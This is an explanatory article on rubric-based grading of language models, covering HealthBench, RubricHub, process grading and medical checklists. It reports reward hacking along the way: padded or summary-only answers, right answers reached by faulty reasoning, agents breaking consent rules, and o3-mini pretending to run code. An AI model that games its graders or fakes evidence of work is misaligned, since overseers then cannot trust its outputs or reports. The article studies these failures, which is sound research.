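# Rubric Compliance as a Misleading Proxy When Grading Model Reasoning

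## What is a rubric score, and what is it supposed to stand for?

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually with points attached, for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. Since about 2025, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also relied on rubrics to test and train their models.

A computer can compare the answer to a sum with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests, but it has no comparable way to check a reply to a worried patient. A rubric breaks the question "is this a good reply?" into smaller yes-or-no questions. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that a rubric lets people see why a reply scored as it did. The older tool, a reward model, is trained to give a text a single number that stands in for human judgment,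 but it gives no reasons for that number.

### A score worked out by hand

Take an invented question: "I'm on warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows the clotting of blood. Suppose a model replies that the user should not take ibuprofen before speaking to a doctor or pharmacist, because the two drugs together make bleeding more likely, and that paracetamol or aspirin would be a better choice. A doctor might have written these five criteria for the question:

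| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen without a doctor's or pharmacist's approval | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +7 | Yes |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | +5 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | No |
| Recommends aspirin | −10 | Yes |

A criterion's weight is the number of points it adds or takes away. The judge, which some papers call the "verifier", fills in the last column and is now usually another language model. The top four rows are presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something. The aspirin row is an absence-based criterion, which penalises an error or unwanted content. It is included because aspirin also makes bleeding more likely.

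The reply earns 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 points and loses 10, which leaves 12. A perfect reply would earn 30. The score is therefore 12/30, or 0.40. Without the words "or aspirin" it would have been 22/30, or 0.73. In general,

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Turning separate verdicts into one number by a weighted sum like this is called additive aggregation. There are alternatives, such as giving no credit at all below a minimum number of criteria, but the weighted sum is the usual choice.

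The formula depends on the judge's decisions about each criterion. The score therefore measures rubric compliance, the degree to which the judge marks an answer as meeting the criteria, regardless of the answer's real quality.

### HealthBench and RubricHub

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, is one of two rubric collections used in most of the experiments on this subject. Liu and Liu (2025) report in *Dissecting HealthBench* that it has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians across 60 countries developed. They also found that 85% of the conversations are in English and that most are synthetic, with no real patient involved. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus*, a similar Chinese benchmark, that a typical HealthBench conversation has about 11 criteria and that the standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

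HealthBench weights run from −10 to +10, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, that the standard treatment has not stopped it, and that blood pressure is falling. The model's answer recommends intravenous fluids (+7) but gives no dose for the clotting factor (0 of 8). It also does not tell the clinician to call for emergency help, so it earns none of the 10 points available for doing so and loses 10 under a separate negative criterion. The total is −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

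Sources disagree on how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero, which hides the difference between a useless answer and a dangerous one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official protocol, keeps the negative scores and clips only the average over all conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same method for HealthBench Professional, a sister test that also adjusts each score for the length of the answer.

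*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is much bigger, and language models wrote its rubrics. It pairs about 110,000 questions with rubrics, a little over half of them in medicine and science and the rest in writing, chat and following instructions. A model first drafts criteria from the question, a reference answer and a set of general principles. The pipeline then merges drafts from several models. Finally, a model compares two strong answers and writes harder criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average. For one question in the dataset, about a patient whose foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery, an answer gets 10 points for explaining the effect of gravity and surgery on blood flow, 10 for listing warning signs, and 6 for calm reassurance.

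RubricHub trains on positive weights only. When Li and colleagues added penalties, the trained model's HealthBench score was lower (63.2 against 66.2), which they attribute to judges being poor at negative criteria. They may well be right, but without penalties a reply loses no points for including something it shouldn't. If the aspirin row is removed from the table above, the reply scores 0.73 with the aspirin still in it.

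Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula another way, so that an answer earns points for avoiding a bad thing:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This score always lies between 0 and 1. The warfarin reply now gets 22/40 = 0.55, and would get 0.80 if it didn't recommend aspirin. A blank page gets 0.25 because it doesn't recommend aspirin. So a rubric score means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

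### The answer, the content and the reasoning

Rubrics are one of several ways to grade a model, and the differences lie in which part of the output each tool looks at.

Outcome grading checks only the final answer, either by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. It works wherever a known solution or a test exists.

A rubric judge reads the whole response. In RubricHub, the judge receives the conversation and a criterion, and returns true or false with a short explanation. If a criterion has several parts, the response must satisfy all of them.

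A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, such as each line of a proof. Process grading is any scoring of the steps or the method, whatever tool is used. Shan and Shao point out that it assumes the reasoning can be split into meaningful steps. A derivation in algebra splits easily, but a diagnosis that weighs six symptoms at once may not.

Rubrics overlap with other grading methods. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an answer checker is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Rubrics can also cover the steps leading to an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps which a right-or-wrong check would miss. But a judge that reads the explanation in a response is still grading text, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

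### Accuracy, usefulness and calibration

A rubric score is supposed to stand for quality, which for most questions people ask a model includes at least three separate things: accuracy, usefulness and calibration. An answer is accurate if its statements are true, and useful if the person who asked can act on it and ends up better off. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. Zheng and colleagues want a medical answer to be factual, give advice the patient can act on in their own circumstances, and be calibrated under uncertainty.

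An answer can have any one of these without the others. Take the warfarin question again.

- **Accuracy alone.** A model replies that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug, and puts its confidence at 50%. The statement is true and does nothing for the headache. If the model attaches 50% to every fact of this sort, and the facts are always right, its confidence is far too low.
- **Usefulness alone.** A model replies that ibuprofen will certainly destroy the warfarin in the blood, so the user should take paracetamol and ring the pharmacist. The explanation is false and the certainty is misplaced. The user does the right thing anyway.
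- **Calibration alone.** A model answers yes-or-no questions about drug combinations by tossing a coin, and gives its confidence as 50% each time. Half of its answers prove true, exactly as stated. Half are wrong, and nobody can act on any of them.

The usual measure for stated probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if not. Lower is better. A confidence of 90% scores 0.01 when the statement is true and 0.81 when it is false. The coin-tosser, whose confidence is always 50%, scores 0.25 every time, so the Brier score penalises ignorance even when calibration is perfect.

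Rubrics handle these targets unevenly. HealthBench sorts its criteria under five headings (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following) and puts the expression of uncertainty under accuracy. The RubricHub rubric for the red foot has a criterion for cautious language, with "likely" as one of its examples. A judge can check a single answer for that word, but needs many answers to check calibration, which is how often the things a model calls likely turn out to be true.

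### From score to reward

A score becomes a training signal through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The model in training is called the policy. The most common method with rubrics is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), the judge scores each one, and the algorithm computes how far each score $R_i$ lies from the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

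$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If four answers to the warfarin question earn 12, 22, 15 and 17 of the 30 points, the average is 16.5 and the values of $A_i$ are about −1.24, +1.51, −0.41 and +0.14. Training then adjusts the policy to make answers like the 22-point and 17-point ones more probable and answers like the other two less probable. Many versions also penalise the policy for drifting too far from a fixed reference model, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) describes, but RubricHub's training omits that penalty.

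Only score differences between answers in the same group affect the update. A criterion that every answer meets therefore has no effect, and training reinforces the best answer in a group even when all of them are very bad. For any given question, one of the two formulas above is a scaled and shifted version of the other, so both give the same $A_i$.

A rubric score can also influence a model when it is used to select training examples. Before the reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six answers per question, kept the answer with the highest rubric score if it passed a threshold, and trained the model to imitate it.

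### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Training maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for a quality nobody can measure easily enough to use directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while that quality stays flat or falls. A model can do this without intending to cheat. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" regardless of content.

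The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, two of which are easy to picture with rubrics. If the proxy is merely imperfect, the top scorer will sometimes be the wrong candidate, as when a basketball coach drafts players on height alone. Hard optimisation can also push behaviour outside the range where the proxy was known to track the goal.

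Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxies on its scores, and optimised against the proxies. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers by proxy score, the large model's score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's starting behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, after which more optimisation lowers that score.

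Over-optimising a measure does not always harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. Neither form is easy to rule out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and show that across all possible policies this holds only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant.

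One way to test a score is to collect answers from models that never trained on it and check whether the higher-scoring answers are better. If they are, the score predicts quality and is a good basis for choosing between two finished models. The test is much weaker evidence of what happens once a policy trains on the score, because the policy will then produce answers unlike those in the test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definitions on this difference. There, a proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, which can happen even with a reasonable proxy.

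RubricHub shows why the distinction matters. After training on its rubrics, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.3 on HealthBench, while GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, scored 67.2. The smaller model may have given better medical advice, or it may have learned to write the kind of answer that earns rubric points. When Li and colleagues applied the same recipe to science, the small model rose from 38.8% to 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The training clearly taught it something, but GPT-5 scores 85.7% on the same test. Because the subject is different, this gap doesn't settle which model gives better medical advice, though it is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the smaller one does.

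Researchers can tell these explanations apart only with a measurement that the policy did not train on. A reference panel is a set of stronger judges, kept out of training, that re-grade the same answers against the same rubric. If the panel does not award points that the training judge gave, the training judge was too generous. Held-out criteria are used only to evaluate the policy, so they test whether the improvement extends beyond the items that earned reward. In a rubric-free comparison, judges decide which of two answers is better without seeing the rubric, which can expose faults that no criterion covers.

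## Why grade the reasoning when the answer could be checked?

Outcome grading gives full marks to any correct answer, however the model reached it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of faulty reasoning that would get full marks. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12. That explanation would confuse a child learning arithmetic from it.

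### Two early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied how often this happens and whether training could prevent it. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in different ways on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the version closest to pure outcome grading, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with a wrong final answer, and the model trained on the rest, over several rounds. In the version closest to pure process grading, the model learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written.

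Both models got the final answer wrong about equally often, in 23.5% of problems for the outcome version and 22.3% for the imitator. When human annotators checked the working in solutions with correct answers, they found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome version's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. The annotators often disagreed, so these figures are rough. Counting only mistakes that both annotators saw lowers the rates to 7.9% and 4.8%, but the imitator still does better.

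More surprisingly, in the same experiments, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with human labels of individual steps (85%) more than with the answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers' explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the policy on this reward model's scores instead of the answer check, the rate of faulty working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. So answer labels can unintentionally produce a kind of process grading, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

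Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for grading steps. The researchers, at OpenAI, applied models based on GPT-4 to MATH, a much harder set of problems. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, mostly stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A ten-step solution with 95% on every step therefore scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

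They used these scores to choose among solutions, not to train a policy. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The process reward model's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, it scored 72.9%, while a reward model trained on final answers scored 63.8% and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. Grading the steps was therefore better at finding correct answers, even though answer correctness is the one thing outcome grading measures directly.

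That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison, using their best process reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled identical sets of solutions in three ways, using the model's grade for each step, its grade for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Training on step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Training on the model's whole-solution grades also worked better than training on the answer check, because the answer check had passed solutions with bad reasoning. Outcome grading therefore rewards solutions that reach the right answer by luck, and when a solution fails, it doesn't show which step was wrong.

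Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers between step labelling and answer checking, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to scale. Uesato's team had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In Lightman's data, a little step labelling does about as well as a lot of answer checking, and step labelling does better when there is more of it.

Collecting more human labels for reasoning steps is expensive, and much of the later work has tried to do without them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is an early example. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists others, including step scorers for models that use tools and scorers trained with formal proof software. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to produce on purpose the side effect that Uesato and colleagues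 noticed. It rewards a judge only for predicting whether a solution is right, and the judge also gets better at checking steps.

Policies, meanwhile, were trained mostly on whether their answers were correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, became a prominent way of training models to reason. It takes few resources and avoids a known weakness of process reward models. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy can learn to exploit them.

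### Miracle steps

A policy trained only on final answers can pick up the habits that Uesato and colleagues saw. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) examined these habits in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then had it write four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics sorted the solutions that had correct answers but faulty reasoning into six types.

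| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero (it isn't) | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle step | Writes down the right value after working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests $n$ = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for every $n$ | 21 |
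| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Many teachers would forgive an unchecked division, but a miracle step is more serious. In one pattern, the model solves an equation, gets $x = -827$, and on the next line writes the correct answer, $x = 73$.

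Coincidences can be just as bad. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of the same three steps: reflect it in the horizontal axis, move it up by 2, and reflect it in the vertical axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The outcome-trained model counted each step as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because any point returns to its starting position after every two rounds. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

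In the human-checked sample, 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers (38%) rested on faulty reasoning. Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Yuan and colleagues picked 32 problems on which every correct answer from the small model had been unsound, and gave them to leading models of September 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them by unsound reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them by unsound reasoning. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the problems were chosen to invite unsound reasoning, and o4-mini wrote so little working that annotators had trouble following it.

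Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, report a similar gap on 150 new problems. The best score for answers alone was 5.8 out of 10, and the best on a blend weighted mostly toward the steps was 5.14. This is weaker evidence than the annotators' readings because the step score also drops when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference, and the judge's ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.64).

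A model that gives the right answer after faulty working may have recalled it. Yuan and colleagues made the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. In AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, against 63% for problems with other kinds of fault. That fits a model that has seen the answer before, fails to derive it, and writes it down anyway. But the evidence is only correlational, and 63% is already high, so recall may also be helping with the other faults.

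As a remedy, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics were meant to accept any valid method and require an explicit link between steps. They trained a small model, which they call the Rubric Reward Model, to mark solutions against these rubrics as Gemini would. They then trained the same Qwen model on about 9,000 problems, with the rubric mark as the reward instead of the answer check.

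The rubric-trained model did better on all four benchmarks. The largest published gain is on AIME 2024, where a problem counted as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer by reasoning that Gemini accepted. The outcome-trained model solved 26.7% of problems and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. If correct answers with unsound reasoning also count, the figures are 57.9% and 83.9%. The rubric-trained model therefore did better even on final answers alone, and this is probably the best single result in favour of grading reasoning where an answer check is available.

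Some of the rubric-trained model's gain may come from Gemini's knowledge and not from the rubric format, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini wrote the rubrics and supplied the marks that the reward model learned from, while the outcome-trained model had no comparable help from a stronger model. Gemini also verified the final results. Human checks found no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model, though Gemini was strict with both models and rejected 93 of 555 solutions that the annotators had accepted.

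They also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count excludes solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, which are the ones a rubric cannot catch. By the annotators' labels, the share of correct answers with any kind of faulty reasoning fell from 38% to 33%. Rubric training seems to have made the model considerably better at mathematics but made its correct answers only a little less likely to rest on faulty reasoning.

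### Questions with no answer to check

Mathematics may understate the case for grading reasoning as well as answers. Uesato and colleagues expected the gap between the two methods to be wider in other domains, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, whereas an assistant that manipulates its users may well raise the satisfaction they report. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing by changing what its users will say later.

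Most questions, like the earlier one about warfarin, have no outcome to check. Developers used to score answers to these questions with reward models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but those scores tend to depend too much on length and formatting. Another option is to ask a judge for a score from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to decide what matters.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric does better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Stronger models wrote the rubrics, which had 7 to 20 items each, using reference answers. Compared with training on a judge's score out of 10 given without a rubric, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that method, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score, which worked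 better than adding up fixed weights for the criteria.

A follow-up experiment shows where the gain comes from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark out of 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
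| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer to compare with added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer scored about the same as the reference answer alone (32.0% against 31.7%), although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly ahead. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge that went into it.

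HealthBench is also graded by rubric, and the judge used here, GPT-4o-mini, also assigned the rewards in training. The 31% gain is therefore a gain in rubric compliance, which is what the model was trained for. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reassuring, since that test has known answers and no rubric.

Rubrics helped the judges as well. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made altered versions of them, and had judges of various sizes score both. Every judge picked out the approved answer more often with the rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. Smaller judges cost less to run, which matters because the judge must score every answer the policy writes during training.

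Instruction following is another area without an answer key. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote checklists for 130,000 requests people had sent to chatbots. Models of different sizes attempt each request, and a larger model lists the ways a response could go wrong and weights each item from 0 to 100. A judge then scores pairs of responses item by item. A short program also checks mechanical items, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, because language models are bad at counting letters. The policy is then trained to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

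They compared the checklists with two leading reward models and with the same judge working without a checklist, on five benchmarks. Only the checklists improved the model on all five. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, the checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, while using the judge without a checklist lowered it to 76.1. The judge was the same, so the checklist must account for the difference. But the title is slightly overstated. Skywork, one of the reward models, did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Checklists are also well suited to three of the five benchmarks, which measure how many of the user's stated requirements a response meets.

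Even so, in the first attempts, some models began to write an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without padding, and in a suitable tone. They gave this requirement the maximum weight.

### When following the procedure is the goal

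Some procedures matter for their own sake, unlike the reasoning and checklists discussed so far, which were valuable because they led to a better answer or explained one. For example, a bank might require its agent, a language model that acts through tools such as search engines, databases and email, to read certain disclosures to a customer before filing a dispute. Two agents can file the same correct dispute even if only one made the disclosures, and a check of the bank's records would show no difference. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, therefore gives each run separate verdicts for the outcome and the process.

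Checking only outcomes can miss many broken rules. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients in long administrative tasks. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Most often, they acted without a permission they needed, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks (81.6%) and broke a rule in 36% of the ones it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The violation rate was highest on the hardest tasks, at 45% of successful runs. A hospital that chose an agent by outcomes alone could easily pick one that shares records without the patient's consent.

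In such cases compliance is part of the target, not a proxy for it. A missing consent form is a failure even if the appointment got booked. It makes sense to score these tasks strictly. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which tests agents on telephone-company support, counts a run as a success only if the outcome is right and the agent made every required check. A standard agent passed 17.5% of the time, and one that the paper's system guided through the whole workflow passed 56.2%.

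Some rules in a protocol, unlike the rule to ask for consent, are precautions against error. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs that had a perfect outcome score. In some cases, the agent added \$248 and \$259 itself, correctly getting \$507, when its instructions told it to use a calculator. The calculator rule exists because models sometimes get sums wrong, so following it is a proxy for accuracy.

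Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) encountered the same rule in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, a position paper arguing that tests of agents in fields like medicine and finance should always include the process. They propose a compliance score. Experts write yes-or-no questions about the steps an agent should take, and a judge answers them after reading the full record of what the agent did. The score is the percentage of yes answers, weighted by how risky each omission would be.

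One of their tasks is to find the total points scored by drivers over 28 in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 found the right total but scored only 84 because it did the addition without the code tool. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for following the procedure almost perfectly, even though it made a mistake in working out which drivers counted and got the total wrong.

Gritta and colleagues take this as a reason to report both accuracy and compliance, and their other results support doing so. On 15 tasks from a public benchmark, o3-mini was right more often than GPT-4.1-mini (40.0% against 33.3%) but had far lower compliance (44.3 against 70.2). In some runs, o3-mini had only pretended to run code or gather data. The study's 20 tasks are too few to rank models, but it is still worth detecting when an agent invents evidence, however accurate its answers are.

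To catch an agent's false claim that it ran the code, a judge needs a record of what the agent did. A judge that reads only the claim may believe it. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore lets a process requirement count only when there is observable evidence for it, such as a tool call or a retrieved document. Written reasoning about a medical or legal question usually provides no such evidence.

### The shared assumption

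Except where they concern rules like consent, these arguments all depend on the premise that an answer or a run that meets the criteria is more likely to be right. Gritta and colleagues state it outright ("better compliance should lead to higher accuracy") and advise a closer look wherever compliance and accuracy diverge. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which grades how agents investigate patient records, allows for both kinds of divergence, since an agent can reach the correct verdict by an improper shortcut, or investigate soundly and misread one result at the end.

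How closely reasoning scores track correctness has to be measured, and the evidence from mathematics is favourable. Lightman and colleagues got more correct answers by selecting solutions based on scores for their steps, and Yuan and colleagues got more by training with rubrics. Both groups could measure the improvement because the problems had known answers. In medicine and general advice, where rubrics are most needed, graders usually have nothing comparable to check against. Gunjal and colleagues reported better medical answers, but most of their evidence was a higher score on another rubric.

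## What did checklists do to examinations of people?

Medical schools have marked clinical skill with checklists since the 1970s. They also had an expert watch the same performance and give a separate opinion of it, which most rubric studies of language models do not do.

The examination is called the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move through a circuit of timed stations. At each one they either carry out a procedure on a model or interview or examine a simulated patient, a person trained to act out an illness. The examiner ticks off actions on a checklist, rates the overall performance, or does both. The checklist is a rubric made up mostly of presence-based criteria.

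Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, describe a typical one, the final examination at a medical school in Rwanda. Each of the 36 students spent 12 minutes at each of 15 stations. Examiners filled in a checklist worth 20 marks, then recorded a fail, a borderline or a pass from their overall impression, without seeing the checklist total. The two scores correlated very strongly across students (0.92, where 1 is perfect), but examiners failed six of the 540 performances on overall impression, while by the paper's account no student failed any station on the checklist. That last claim is a little surprising, because at one station the checklist average was 73% with a standard deviation of 11 points, and a normal spread would put about seven students below the 64.4% pass mark.

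### Two classic comparisons

Regehr and colleagues published the best-known comparison of checklists and overall ratings in surgery in 1998. They tested 53 surgical residents, doctors in their first to sixth year of specialist training, at eight stations where they operated on physical models. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist for that operation and then gave an overall rating, while a second surgeon gave only an overall rating.

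Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. Overall ratings were also more consistent from station to station (0.89 when the surgeon filled in a checklist first, 0.85 without one) than checklist scores were (0.79). Filling in the checklist first did not significantly improve the surgeon's rating. The results were similar when the team predicted independent evaluations of the finished operations, which are closer to what a patient cares about than years of training are.

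So in surgery the checklist was a decent measure, but the overall rating was better. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared medical students on hospital placements, family-practice residents and experienced family physicians. According to the summary by Ahmed Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, the experienced physicians scored significantly lower than both groups of trainees on checklists, but significantly higher on overall ratings.

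### Why would a better doctor score lower?

The usual explanation is that experts need to ask fewer questions. Mahmoud describes novices as collecting large amounts of information in no particular order, whereas experts respond to what the patient says and skip steps that no longer matter. Doctors get no credit on a checklist for questions they rightly leave out.

In an invented station, a man has chest pain and the checklist has 20 questions. A student asks 16 of them and scores 80%, but can't say what is wrong. A cardiologist asks nine of them and learns that the pain comes on when the man climbs stairs and fades when he rests. She recognises angina and spends the remaining time explaining the treatment, but scores 45%.

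This account is plausible, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) videotaped 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews each and coded every utterance. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said, as the account predicts, but the only statistically significant difference between the groups was in how they used summary statements. The researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to count and classify, which suggests that adding an item for expertise would not fix the checklist.

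Removing items seems more promising. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) asked four clinicians which items on the checklists for six cases, each about 20 items long, helped to tell the competing diagnoses apart. The researchers then scored 155 final-year students on the full lists and on shorter lists of only those items.

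| Measure | Full checklist | Diagnostic items only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the completed checklists (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well an item separates strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalisability of the score | 0.504 | 0.533 |

In the chest-pain example, suppose that eight of the 20 questions help to distinguish angina from other causes, and that the cardiologist asked all eight and the student five. On those eight questions alone, she scores 100% and he scores 63%. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not test that reversal, since they examined only students in the same year, and the gain in generalisability was small. But dropping more than half the marks for thoroughness, as in the example, need not make a test worse, and in their data the shorter lists did better on all four measures.

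### The case for checklists

In 2019, Wood and Pugh re-examined the claim that checklists miss expertise, which medical educators had come to treat almost as doctrine. They point out that it rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They looked at 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. At 13 stations, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with each year of training. Only one station showed a rise in ratings without a rise in checklist scores.

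This is good evidence against the doctrine in its general form. It is weaker evidence about experts, because Wood and Pugh's residents were still in training, while the physicians in the 1999 study had finished theirs. Checklist scores could reflect a doctor's progress from beginner to competent but not reflect progress after that.

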